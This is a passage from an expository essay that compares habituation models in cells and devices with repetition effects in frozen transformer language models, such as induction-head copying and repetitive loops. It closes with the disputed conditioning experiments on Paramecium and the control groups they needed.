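The basic model also accounts for part of the frequency hallmark, since more frequent stimulation produces a deeper decline. If the pulses in the worked example arrive every second period instead of every period, more of x drains between them, so the fourth response is 0.55 instead of 0.45, and the responses level off at 0.47 instead of 0.29.

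However, recovery is slower after frequent stimulation, while the revised hallmark requires it to be faster. After a long series of pulses in every period, x takes 14 silent periods to drain far enough for a response of 0.9, compared with 12 after a long series at half that frequency. A single leaky memory can't meet the requirement because it always drains at the same proportional rate and starts from a higher level after frequent stimulation.

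Smart and colleagues solve this by putting two units in series, with the first unit's output feeding the second. The first unit's memory drains much faster than the second's, fifty times faster in one of their simulations. Under frequent stimulation, the fast memory fills up and blocks most of the signal, so little reaches the slow memory. When the pulses stop, the fast memory soon empties and the slow one has little to clear, so the response recovers quickly. The psychologist John Staddon had found in the 1990s that units in series could produce this effect.

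The mechanism also gets the effect of intensity backwards. A stronger pulse fills x more and so produces a deeper decline, whereas real organisms habituate more readily to weak stimuli. A gate placed before the memory can correct this. Smart and colleagues use one that converts an input u into 2u/(1 + u²), which leaves an input of 1 unchanged but reduces an input of 10 to about 0.2.

Stimulus specificity requires a second input channel. In the version the review suggests, each channel has its own leaky memory, and the largest output determines the response. Repeating one stimulus fills only one memory, so a stimulus in the other channel still gets a full response. But two sets of receptors would behave the same way if one set lost sensitivity, which is the problem with the quinine and caffeine results in slime moulds.

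For dishabituation, Smart and colleagues add a depletion term:

dx/dt = βu − αx − κvx

Here v is 1 while the second stimulus is present and 0 otherwise. If κ is large, even a brief second stimulus empties the memory, and the next response to the old stimulus returns to full strength. In the dual-process theory, by contrast, the habituated pathway stays weakened. The depletion term is not evidence against that theory, because the modellers added it to reproduce the hallmark.

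### Biochemical circuits

Writing down a leaky memory doesn't show that a cell could make one from its contents. In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of proteins that enzymes switch between an active and an inactive form, for instance by adding or removing a phosphate group. Such switches are common in cells.

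Eckert and colleagues began with two small networks. In one, the stimulus activates both a response protein and a memory protein, and the memory protein switches the response off. In the other, the response itself activates the memory. Both easily produced a response that declined and recovered, but a long search found no settings that also made them sensitive to stimulus frequency. They concluded that a declining response alone is not enough evidence of habituation.

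Like Staddon, they then connected networks in series. Their main model has two copies of the first network and 14 adjustable parameters. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best settings, to find settings that made the model habituate faster both when stimuli were more frequent and when they were weaker. The best version took 25 pulses to habituate and 2,063 time units to recover when pulses were 25 units apart, and 14 pulses and 1,549 units when they were 15 units apart. The other hallmarks that involve a single stimulus then appeared without further searching, although long-term habituation did so only if it is loosely defined as a slow recovery from the same process.

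Again, one memory was fast and the other slow, with decay rates that differed by a factor of about 26. More frequent pulses raised the level of the fast memory and lowered that of the slow one. Eckert and colleagues call this effect "reversal", and they found it in all four networks they built in series and in their reanalysis of Staddon's model.

Eckert and colleagues' finding that a single network lacks frequency sensitivity seems to conflict with the simpler model, where more frequent pulses produce a deeper decline. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups measure speed. Smart and colleagues compare responses at the same pulse number, while Eckert and colleagues count the pulses until one response is less than 1 per cent smaller than the one before. In the worked example, a pulse in every period gives a smaller response at every step after the first than pulses half as often,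 but takes 14 pulses rather than 8 to level off by Eckert and colleagues' criterion. The same single memory is therefore frequency sensitive by the first measure but not by the second, and the 2009 wording, "more rapid and/or more pronounced", permits both measures.

Which of two animals has habituated more can also depend on when the experimenter measures the response. Allan Wagner's group habituated rats to sounds and, after a rest, tested them all with the same sound. Rats trained with frequent sounds responded less during training than rats trained with less frequent sounds, but more in the test. Some psychologists regard the later test as the better measure of what an animal has learned. Eckert and colleagues' model reproduces both results because frequent pulses leave less in the slow memory.

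Pesheva's account of the research for Harvard Medical School, *How Cells Habituate*, describes single cells as "agents that can learn". That goes well beyond the simulations, which show that ordinary cell chemistry could produce these hallmarks but not that any cell contains the simulated networks. Some laboratory evidence comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Koshland and his co-workers repeatedly exposed a line of rat tumour cells to chemical stimuli. The cells released less and less noradrenaline, and the decline depended on the frequency and intensity of the stimuli. Koshland's group did not test whether frequent stimulation also led to faster recovery.

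Two of the four networks begin with a receptor that temporarily cannot respond after being active, and these networks also met all seven single-stimulus hallmarks. A mechanism that includes a loss of receptor sensitivity can therefore pass every single-stimulus test. Eckert and colleagues say that separate controls are needed to rule out desensitized receptors and tired effectors.

### Muscles, capacitors and nickel oxides

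The review treats only two of the ten hallmarks, decline and spontaneous recovery, as necessary for a system to habituate. But a tired muscle also shows both, so these two alone can't distinguish habituation from fatigue.

*The development of peripheral fatigue and short-term recovery during self-paced high-intensity exercise* reports on muscle fatigue in people during a time trial lasting about six minutes. The researchers stimulated the muscles electrically, so a loss of effort could not explain a weaker contraction. By the end, the force had fallen to between 33 and 68 per cent of its original level, depending on the method of stimulation. Most of the decline came in the first 40 per cent of the exercise, and the muscles recovered significantly within a minute or two of stopping. Reversibility therefore can't distinguish habituation from fatigue unless fatigue means permanent damage, although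 *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, a paper on habituation in human cells, describes it as the condition that does.

The leaky-memory equations describe the muscle reasonably well if x stands for some by-product of contraction that builds up during work and clears during rest. Fatigue depends on the work done, whereas x in the basic model depends on the stimulus. This difference counts against fatigue as the explanation for the decline in Wood's Stentor cells. But a decline that depended on the number of contractions could still have been habituation. In the second of Eckert and colleagues' small networks, the response drives the memory, and two of these networks in series meet the same seven hallmarks.

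Non-living devices can also meet the two conditions. Smart and colleagues designed an electrical circuit from two resistors, a capacitor and a diode. Each voltage pulse charges the capacitor a little, and the charge leaks away between pulses. The capacitor's voltage is x, and the diode lets current reach the output only when the incoming pulse exceeds that voltage by enough. In a simulation with one pulse per second, the output fell over 15 pulses and returned to its original size after a 15-second pause. A switch that discharges the capacitor produces dishabituation.

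The electrical resistance of certain nickel oxides also changes less and less with repeated stimulation. Here the condition on recovery does exclude most of the versions that researchers stimulate with hydrogen gas, because they don't return to normal when the gas stops. They need a change of surroundings or a counter-stimulus, such as a pulse of ozone. But a version stimulated only with electricity returns to its original resistance when left alone. An engineer who wanted to store information in the material would consider this recovery a defect.

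Even a pair of equations for animal populations can appear to habituate. In *Training Ecosystems*, Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026) simulated two competing species and repeatedly added extra animals to one of them. They included no separate memory and kept the parameters fixed during each run. In about 3.2 per cent of roughly 220,000 parameter combinations, the population recovered faster after each addition, which they called habituation. In 30 per cent it recovered more slowly each time, which they called sensitization. But the label depended heavily on which quantity they chose as the response. When they measured the size of the lasting change instead of the recovery time, most of the runs that had shown a trend on both measures counted as sensitization on one and habituation on the other.

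Samanta and colleagues are happy with a broad result because they expect learning to be almost everywhere. Anyone can use "learning" that broadly, but then finding that Stentor learns would tell us very little about it.

The two conditions make more sense given that Smart and colleagues wanted to find the dynamics common to all habituating systems. They warn against treating the hallmarks as a definitive checklist, and they acknowledge that a good fit between the equations and an animal's behaviour doesn't show what x is. They also describe a later model of Stentor, from the same group as Rajan's experiments, in which habituation results from receptors becoming inactive and then available again. This closely resembles the sensory adaptation that the standard definition excludes.

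Decline and recovery are too easy to satisfy as a minimum for learning. Restoring the requirement to rule out fatigue excludes the muscle but not the circuit. The circuit's diode and output resistor work as well after a hundred pulses as before the first, and a large enough pulse still gets through. Requiring more of the hallmarks, which were never designed to separate organisms from devices, doesn't exclude the circuit either, because each one seems to need only another component or two.

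Decline and recovery can still rule systems out, since a system that shows neither is not habituating. But a positive result should carry little weight until controls have been run. For Stentor, the persuasive evidence was that stimulating one region of the cell's surface habituated the whole cell. A language model whose response fell with repetition and returned after a break would need similarly strong evidence. Its frozen weights would not count against it, because a leaky memory habituates with all its parameters fixed.

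## What repetition does inside a frozen transformer

To run the habituation tests on a language model, an experimenter must first decide what corresponds to a tap, a contraction and a rest. The tap is the easiest to match, since any word, sentence or longer passage that occurs several times in the context can serve as the stimulus.

Rest is harder to reproduce in a language model. A habituated Stentor recovers during fifteen minutes without stimulation because its chemistry keeps running, whereas a language model computes only when it processes a token. If someone leaves a conversation for an hour, the key-value cache and the next-token probabilities stay the same. An experimenter can therefore withhold the stimulus only by giving the model other tokens.

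But spontaneous recovery is hard to separate from dishabituation, because the tokens between repetitions are also stimuli. In both tests, the model processes different text and then the old item again. The closest substitute for a biologist's resting group is probably bland filler of the same length as the striking text in the dishabituation group.

The obvious measure of the response is the probability that the model gives to the repeated item. Researchers often report surprisal instead, which is −log₂ of that probability (1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 6.6 bits for 0.01). Surprisal falls as the probability rises, so the same result is an increase on one measure and a decline on the other. One argument for using surprisal is that it resembles the mismatch that drives the response in Sokolov's theory. However, the researcher calculates surprisal from the model's output and the word that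 actually came next.

Even on this more favourable measure, the transformer does not habituate. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) used short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer, the surprisal of a ten-noun list fell to 2 per cent of its original level on the second reading. When the second list contained new nouns instead, its surprisal was still 96 per cent of the first list's. The decline was specific to the repeated list, but it barely changed as the text between the two readings grew from 26 to 435 tokens. GPT-2 therefore showed no spontaneous recovery, which Smart and colleagues treat as necessary for habituation. Armeni and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of the text forward. Its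 surprisal fell less, and the reduction lasted only across short gaps, so on this measure it was closer to habituating than GPT-2 was.

The rest of this comparison uses probability, because it determines what the model writes.

### Copying through attention

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own query, key and value weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence.

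Suppose a story mentions "Doctor Quill" and "Doctor" appears again some pages later. In the earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the token that follows it, so the numbers at "Quill" include a trace of "Doctor". In the later layer, the second head forms a query at the new "Doctor" that matches the keys of tokens with that trace, so "Quill" gets a large share of the attention. The head then raises the score for "Quill" as the next token.

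The second head is the induction head. The same weights work for any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens. In small attention-only models, switching the heads off removed much of the benefit of earlier context. For large models, the evidence that they account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

A transformer can copy the meaning of a passage without copying its exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words or concepts, in addition to the heads that copy individual tokens. With the token-level heads disabled, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have reproduced exactly.

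People get better at predicting repeated text much more gradually than GPT-2 does. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, two to four times in a row, and asked them at intervals to guess the next word. Their accuracy improved modestly with each presentation, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after one presentation. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy dropped from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

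Further copies raise the probability further, and the attention formula suggests why. Suppose a ten-token sentence has already occurred n times, after 100 tokens of other text. At some point in the next copy, an induction head gives a comparison score of 4 to the n tokens that would continue the sentence correctly, and a score of 0 to everything else. Attention weights each token by the exponential of its score, and e⁴ is 54.6, so the correct tokens together receive

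54.6n / (54.6n + 9n + 100)

This share of attention is 0.33 after one copy, 0.48 after two and 0.65 after five, and it approaches a ceiling of 0.86. Measured probabilities follow a similar curve, although a share of attention is not itself a probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated sentences up to 100 times in the context of a 750-million-parameter model. After a single repetition, more than 90 per cent of the tokens became more probable. The average probability then rose with almost every copy until it levelled off. It also rose for strings of random words, though more slowly than for ordinary sentences.

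These models therefore show the reverse of the first hallmark of habituation.

### From copying to loops

A model's output is added to its context, so each response becomes part of the next stimulus. A Stentor's contraction, by contrast, does not cause the next tap on its dish. Once a model has written the same sentence twice, a third copy is more probable than the second was, and the model can get stuck repeating it. The risk is greatest under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

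Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences to Pythia, a family of open research models. 82 per cent of the continuations became repetitive under greedy decoding. The probability of the repeated text increased with each cycle, as in the earlier work.

More capable models also get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With little randomness in the choice of tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37 per cent. More randomness removed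 most of the loops.

Pipis and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial path-finding task, which let them control the training data exactly. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the trained model's probability of continuing a loop climbed towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. The escalation therefore depends partly on the training data, and ordinary training text contains some passages that repeat many times.

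The effect of repetition seems to weaken as models improve. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) tested 45 small models trained on speech addressed to children. Repeating a word made it more probable at every model size, with diminishing returns, but the increase was smaller in models that predicted text better. The trend did not indicate that the effect would disappear or reverse.

Attention alone does not explain looping either. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, repeatedly fed 17 models their own most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Eight tended to settle on one token and repeat it indefinitely. Among models of similar size trained on the same text collection, Pythia did this, but another transformer, GPT-Neo, did not, and neither did two recurrent models. The test is very narrow, since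 the behaviour disappeared in four of six models when the context grew to 16 tokens. Still, the comparison suggests that something other than architecture, size or training text affects whether a model settles on one token.

### Adding a decrement

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, used the word "habituation" for a remedy against repetitive loops in generated text. He gave base models, which have had no training as assistants, a one-sentence opening and made them continue it for 4,500 tokens. They usually began repeating themselves within a few hundred tokens, and one wrote "Highly recommended." over and over for two thousand.

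The remedy is a repetition penalty in the software that picks tokens. The software counts how many times each token has occurred in the last 512 positions and divides its probability by 1.15 for every occurrence. Five occurrences cut the probability by about half, and ten cut it to about a quarter. In the main model, the share of passages that mostly copied earlier text fell from 67 to 27 per cent.

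The penalty closely resembles the minimal mechanism that Smart and colleagues describe. The count is a memory of recent stimulation, and the division is a nonlinear readout. The penalty is specific to each token, and it wears off as old occurrences drop out of the 512 positions. But the network contributes nothing to this, because it produces the same probabilities for any given text with or without the penalty. The network and the token-picking software habituate only as a combined system.

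Ono Filho was mainly interested in a second remedy, in which a new opening such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," interrupts the text every few hundred tokens. Another AI model rated the results as more surprising than those from the penalty alone. The remedy looks a little like dishabituation, because an unrelated stimulus revives an unresponsive system. However, he used four interruptions in rotation, and the model began to repeat what it had written after the same interruption earlier. When the interruptions came every 150 to 300 tokens, 65 to 80 per cent of the passages after them were mostly replays. We would expect induction heads to have this effect, because a repeated opening cues whatever followed it last time.

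Training can also build a decrement into the network itself. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on artificially repeated sentences, using a loss function that is lowest when each token's probability is a fixed fraction λ of its value in the previous copy. If λ is 0.5, the target halves with every repetition. After fine-tuning, the weights can stay frozen while the probability declines in context. This method reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A separate test would be needed to show whether the probability recovers after a stretch of other text.

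Some suppression develops in ordinary training too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed Pythia models through training on prompts in which a name occurs twice. Copying appeared first. Later, one attention head began attending much more to the repeated name and lowering its score as the next token. Mahaut and Franzon likewise found heads that favoured a token outside the loop when they put the repeated text in the prompt themselves, and these heads became more numerous and stronger with each cycle. They were too weak to stop the loop, but a transformer can evidently contain parts that counteract repetition more strongly as it continues.

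### A decline one clause later

The best evidence for a decline in an unmodified model comes from *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026). Its prompts repeat a noun between one and thirty times. In one version, the model has to predict the word right after the repetitions. In the other, the repetitions are followed by the start of a new sentence, which the model has to continue, as in "river river river. The word I keep thinking about is".

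Immediately after the block, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off, as the work on copying would predict. After the new sentence, the probability at first rose with the number of copies, then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it reached 0.22 with three copies and fell to 0.07 with thirty. It also fell when the new sentence called for the repeated word, so the apparent change of topic does not fully explain the drop.

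Wang's main result is that all 13 models showed a drop, measured as how far each word's probability with thirty copies lies below its highest value across a set of copy counts. That set includes thirty, so the drop can't be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive. The average curves, which are better evidence, turned downwards before thirty copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of 42 further combinations of model, language and sentence. Cutting the block from thirty copies to three clearly raised the noun's probability in two of four models, made no clear difference in the third and lowered it in the fourth, where it had peaked at ten copies.

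Wang attributes the fall to exact repetition rather than prompt length, because the effect vanished when random words or thirty copies of an unrelated word replaced the block. But those prompts no longer contained the noun, so its probability was bound to be tiny. A better control would keep three copies of "river" and add 27 other words. Length is still an unlikely explanation, since thirty words is a very short prompt and the noun remained easy to predict immediately after the block.

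An initial rise followed by a decline is compatible with the first hallmark of habituation. An experimenter could test for recovery by putting a few hundred tokens of filler between the block and the new sentence. If the result for the noun were then as good after thirty copies as after three, the decline would have worn off.

Showing that the fall is specific to "river" would require a second noun that occurs once in the same block and keeps the probability it has when the rest of the block consists of varied words. A rise in some other word's probability would not be enough, because probabilities always add up to one and a fall for "river" has to raise something else.

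### Long contexts as a candidate for fatigue

If a model's response to an item declines, the model may just be getting worse at everything. Models can do worse as their contexts get longer. This looks rather like fatigue, but nothing in the model wears out, because the weights and the cached keys and values of earlier text stay the same.

One possible cause is dilution. The shares of attention add up to one, so every extra token competes for them. Take an item with a comparison score of 4 among n other items with a score of 0. Its share is

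54.6 / (54.6 + n)

| Other items | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

The item and the query are identical in all three rows. The score would not have to be much higher to offset the competition from other items. With 1,000 other items, a score of 8.6 restores the share to 0.85. Training can produce such scores, so a model may or may not overcome dilution. GPT-2's memory for lists of nouns hardly declined over 435 tokens. A similar transformer that Armeni and colleagues trained on much less text did slightly worse as the gap grew.

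Dilution affects new items as well as repeated ones, much as fatigue weakens the response to every stimulus. A new item with a score of 4 would also get a share of only 0.05 among 1,000 others. Repetition works against dilution, since ten copies of the item among the same 1,000 others would get 0.35 between them. A tired muscle recovers when the work stops, but for a model rest consists of more tokens, which dilute the item further, and the loss is reversed only by removing text from the context.

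Simple dilution doesn't explain all the measured declines. It would affect every position in a prompt equally, but Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often made less use of information in the middle of a long prompt than at the beginning or end. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how large the effect is today.

Ono Filho's experiments in 2026 showed a problem with long contexts that differs from dilution. The old text had too much influence on the new text, rather than too little. Some of his models kept all their earlier text at each interruption, while others kept only the opening sentence. The second group wrote passages that the rater found more surprising (3.75 against 2.90 on a ten-point scale) and slightly more coherent, partly because they had nothing to replay.

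Dilution does not explain Wang's result either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention to each copy fell as the number of copies grew, but the total for the whole block rose from about 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with thirty. The other two models of this type Wang examined showed the same pattern. The noun became less probable even though it received more attention overall, which fits active suppression better than a loss of access. These measurements cover only ten words, and Wang did not intervene on the attention to test whether it caused the drop in probability.

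### Fading memory

In a system with fading memory, the influence of past input on present output dies away. If two inputs have been the same for long enough, their outputs are nearly the same, however different the inputs were before. The leaky memory behind the minimal habituation mechanism is the simplest example, and Smart and colleagues point out that fading memory appears in behaviour as spontaneous recovery.

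State-space models are language models built around such a memory. In the simplest version, a layer keeps a state x and updates it at every token:

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ

Here u is the layer's input, and a and b are parameters. If a is 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 100 further tokens and to less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000. Real models have many such quantities per layer, which decay at different rates. In the Mamba architecture, the rate also depends on the current token, so the model can keep some information and quickly drop the rest.

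Attention has no equivalent of *a*. The share of attention a token receives depends on how well its key matches the query, and a good match counts as much from 5,000 tokens away as from five, unless the way the model handles position changes this. This is why Smart and colleagues say transformers are not a fading-memory architecture.

Dilution makes each old token matter less as the text grows, but it does the same to recent tokens, so it differs from fading memory. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens. If the first 900 are replaced, 90 per cent of what the head averages is different, even though the last 100 tokens are the same. With fading memory, those last 100 would largely determine the result.

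To make a transformer forget, researchers have to add a bias towards recent text. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) tested one that lowers a token's comparison score in proportion to its distance, so that the token's weight decays exponentially. Vaidya and colleagues fitted a different recency bias to one layer of GPT-2. This brought the model's predictions on repeated text closer to people's, reducing the error by about 40 per cent on prompts they had not used for fitting.

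A sliding window also limits memory, because each token can attend only to the last W tokens. Information can still travel further by passing from layer to layer, so with W = 1,000 and 20 layers it could reach about 20,000 tokens ahead. Once the stimulus is further back than that, the model is in the state it would have been in if the stimulus had never occurred, so "rest" has a definite length.

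Hybrid models mix state-space or other recurrent layers with attention. The whole model can have fading memory if all the attention layers use short windows. But if even one layer can attend to the entire context, an early sentence may still have its full effect at the end.

Fading memory would let a model's response recover after a decline, but it would not cause the decline. In a state-space model that makes repeated text more probable, that increase would fade over time.

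### The ten hallmarks in a frozen transformer

The conclusions below apply to a transformer that attends to its whole context and runs without a repetition penalty. "Response" means the probability the model assigns to the repeated item.

| Hallmark | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline | Failed directly after the repeated text, met one clause later | Copying raises the probability in the first case. In the second, Wang found that the average curve turned downwards in 12 of 13 models. |
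| 2. Spontaneous recovery | Undefined for a pause, untested for other tokens | The cache does not change during a pause. Wang put no filler between the repeated block and the new sentence. |
| 3. Potentiation | Untested | The test needs a recovery between two series in the same context. |
| 4. Frequency | Untested | Wang's copies always came one after another. The test needs the same number of copies at different spacings. |
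| 5. Intensity | Undefined | Tokens have no obvious strength. Initial probability might serve, but Xu and colleagues linked it to a faster rise, not to a decline. |
| 6. Accumulation | Untested | The decline would first have to level off, and Wang stopped at thirty copies. |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | Untested | Wang's controls replaced the repeated noun instead of adding a second one to the same block. |
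| 8. Dishabituation | Untested | Ono Filho measured the quality of the text after an interruption, not the return of a weakened response. |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | Undefined until a dishabituating stimulus is known | There is nothing yet to repeat. |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Undefined in hours or days | A saved cache stays the same for any length of time, and a cleared one leaves no trace in the weights. |

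## Telling association from sensitization in single cells

All ten hallmarks of habituation describe the response to one repeated stimulus. An association involves two stimuli. Psychologists call the signal the conditioned stimulus (CS) and the event it predicts the unconditioned stimulus (US). In Pavlov's experiments with dogs, the US was food.

Suppose an experimenter shocks a cell ten times, each time during a vibration, and the cell then recoils from the vibration alone. It may have learned that vibrations predict shocks, or the shocks may have sensitized it, so that it would recoil from almost anything. Psychologists call the second case pseudoconditioning, because the cell responds to the conditioned stimulus (the vibration) as though it had been conditioned.

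### Unpaired and random controls

The usual remedy is an unpaired control, like the dogs that got lights and meals separately. A second group of cells gets the same number of vibrations and shocks, but never together, so sensitization should affect both groups equally.

In 1967 the psychologist Robert Rescorla objected that the unpaired group can also learn from the vibration, because it predicts a period without shock. Animals that learn this may respond to the vibration less than they otherwise would. The paired group could then look conditioned by comparison, even if sensitization caused all of its responses. Rescorla recommended a "truly random" control, in which the experimenter schedules the vibration and the shock independently, so that the vibration predicts neither shock nor its absence.

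These groups differ in contingency, which is how much more likely the US is when the CS is present than when it is absent:

ΔP = P(US given CS) − P(US given no CS)

Suppose a session has 100 short periods, with the vibration on in 20 and off in the other 80. The experimenter could distribute the shocks among these periods in several ways.

| Group | Shocks in the 20 periods with vibration | Shocks in the 80 periods without | Contingency |
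|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 10 | 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Unpaired | 0 | 10 | 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 |
| Random, same number of shocks as paired | 2 | 8 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Random, same number of pairings as paired | 10 | 40 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

The groups in the top and bottom rows both get ten pairings of vibration and shock, but in the bottom group the vibration doesn't predict shock, because a shock is just as likely without it. Rescorla and many later experimenters found that animals respond less to the CS in this case, even with the same number of pairings. The bottom group also gets five times as many shocks as the paired group, so sensitization alone should make it respond more. If it responds less, sensitization can't explain the difference.

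In short experiments, random scheduling may by chance give some control animals several early pairings, which they may learn from. That would shrink the difference between the groups, so it is more likely to hide real conditioning than to produce a false positive.

### A wire coated with bacteria

The most disputed evidence for conditioning in a single cell comes from Beatrice Gelber's experiments on *Paramecium aurelia*. Gershman and colleagues have reconstructed the experiments and the argument over them. *Paramecium aurelia* eats bacteria, and Gelber tested whether the cells would learn to approach a wire that had repeatedly carried bacteria.

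In 1952 she reported two experiments in which she repeatedly dipped a wire into a small pool of cells. On every third training trial, she coated the wire with bacteria and left it in for 15 seconds. Before and after training, she dipped a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More clung after training than before, and more than in an untrained group. In the second experiment, another group was trained with only a clean wire and showed no sign of conditioning, so exposure to the wire was not enough to produce the effect.

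Gelber used a single mating type to prevent sexual reproduction and small amounts of bacteria to suppress self-fertilization. Both processes reorganize the cell's nucleus, where she initially thought the memory might be.

Gershman and colleagues conclude that the effect required the combination of wire and bacteria. But to show this, Gelber would also have needed a group that received the same bacteria at other times, without the wire, because the food alone might have made the cells more likely to cling to any surface.

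Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with Paramecium, raised this possibility in 1957. He suggested that bacteria attract the cells to surfaces in general, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide, and showed that adding bacteria to a culture made more cells attach to the bottom of the slide. However, he did not use a wire in this experiment, and Gelber could not reproduce the result. Gershman and colleagues add that a general attraction to surfaces might have reduced Gelber's effect, because the wire touched the slide and the cells would have been drawn to both.

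Jensen's other objection was more serious. Fluid he sampled after training contained large numbers of bacteria near the wire but not farther away. Gelber's clean wire might therefore have gone into a patch of leftover food, and the cells that gathered there could have been feeding without remembering anything. This problem hardly arises with dogs, because the experimenter can take the meat away, but in a drop of water some of the US can stay exactly where the CS will next appear. An unpaired control would solve the problem only if the experimenter released the bacteria at the same spot. Otherwise, only the paired group would have food left where the wire goes in.

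Gelber replied that she had routinely stirred the slide between trials. She also pointed out that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers and had put the bacteria in distilled water instead of culture fluid. She compared measuring leftover bacteria this way to putting a dish of steak in an empty room to see how much a hungry dog would leave. She added that, after training, the wire and food together produced a stronger response than food alone.

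Jensen answered that her stirring was not enough to disperse the bacteria. He also thought a blind filter feeder should be compared not to a dog but to an earthworm, which eats its way through the soil and comes across richer patches by chance. Another psychologist, Kellogg, remarked that the earthworm was a poor choice because there was ample evidence that worms can learn.

Gelber had also found that the cells did not approach the wire when she tested them in the dark. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* suggests that they may have become attracted to the wire's reflection or shadow. The result seems to count against the explanation that leftover food attracted the cells, because the food would still have been there in the dark. But testing in the dark also differed from the training conditions, and the darkness may have changed how the cells moved.

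### The stirring test

Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's procedure soon after this exchange and got the same effect. But when they stirred the fluid vigorously right after the last training trial and tested the cells again, the conditioned response had disappeared. They concluded that the cells had been responding to leftover bacteria, which the stirring had dispersed.

James McConnell, a psychologist known for his work on flatworms, objected that Katz and Deterline had not checked how vigorous stirring affects Paramecium. He wrote that even a thoroughly trained rat might choose not to run a maze after a good shaking. Katz and Deterline could have checked by lowering a freshly baited wire after the stirring. If the cells had ignored even that, the stirring would have disturbed them too much for the test to mean anything.

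Research on flatworms, McConnell's own field, gives a reason to be careful with conditioning results from this period. He had reported conditioning in these animals, which have nervous systems, but *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) describes unsuccessful attempts to condition two species with both historical and modern methods. In one test, 18 worms received dim ultraviolet light as a signal for shock, and their responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training.

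Gershman and colleagues interpret the stirring test as contingency degradation. Before the stirring, the cells had met bacteria mainly when the wire was present. Afterwards, bacteria were everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted food. On this reading, the cells had learned an association, and they stopped responding because it no longer held.

The stirring test can't distinguish this explanation from Jensen's, because both predict that the cells will stop gathering at the wire once the bacteria spread away from it. This explanation also depends on Jensen's premise, since stirring could have degraded the contingency only if there were enough leftover bacteria to spread around. Those bacteria could have attracted the cells directly before stirring dispersed them.

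Gelber's own stirring also poses a difficulty for the new reading. If stirring degrades the contingency, hers should have done so throughout training, yet she still found an effect. Gershman and colleagues could reply that she used fewer bacteria or stirred more gently.

An experimenter could also separate the two explanations by testing different groups at different times after the stirring. If the cells had learned an association, they would need time to encounter food away from the wire before their response weakened, because contingency degradation is itself a kind of learning. Under Jensen's explanation, the response should disappear as soon as the bacteria disperse.

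Better still, an experimenter could wash the trained cells, move them to fresh fluid without bacteria and lower a clean wire. With no leftover food to attract them or degrade the contingency, they should approach the wire only if they had learned something about it. The experimenter could also put untrained cells in the old fluid, where they should gather at the wire if Jensen was right. Gershman and colleagues don't describe either test in their account of the dispute.

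They nevertheless believe that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning", which goes too far because her main result still has two good explanations. Her critics didn't refute her, and her later finding that the effect could last for hours is harder to explain by leftover food, though bacteria can multiply in that time. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism "stuck" because people were already inclined to believe that single cells can't learn. That may explain why psychologists forgot Gelber's work, but it doesn't answer Jensen's objection.

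### Escape from a tube

Other researchers looked for operant conditioning, in which an organism learns from the consequences of its own actions. In 1911 Day and Bentley put Paramecium into a capillary tube so narrow that the cells had trouble turning round, and found that they turned faster with practice. French used a wider tube in 1940, and over repeated trials his cells became faster at escaping by swimming downwards. Psychologists who saw this as associative learning assumed that touching the walls was unpleasant and that relief strengthened whichever movement had brought it about.

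A group at Mankato State University in Minnesota repeated the tube experiments in the 1970s. They found that the improvement did not depend on the tube's diameter, the time between trials, or the fluid's temperature or acidity. This ruled out several physical explanations, but it didn't show that escape had caused the improvement.

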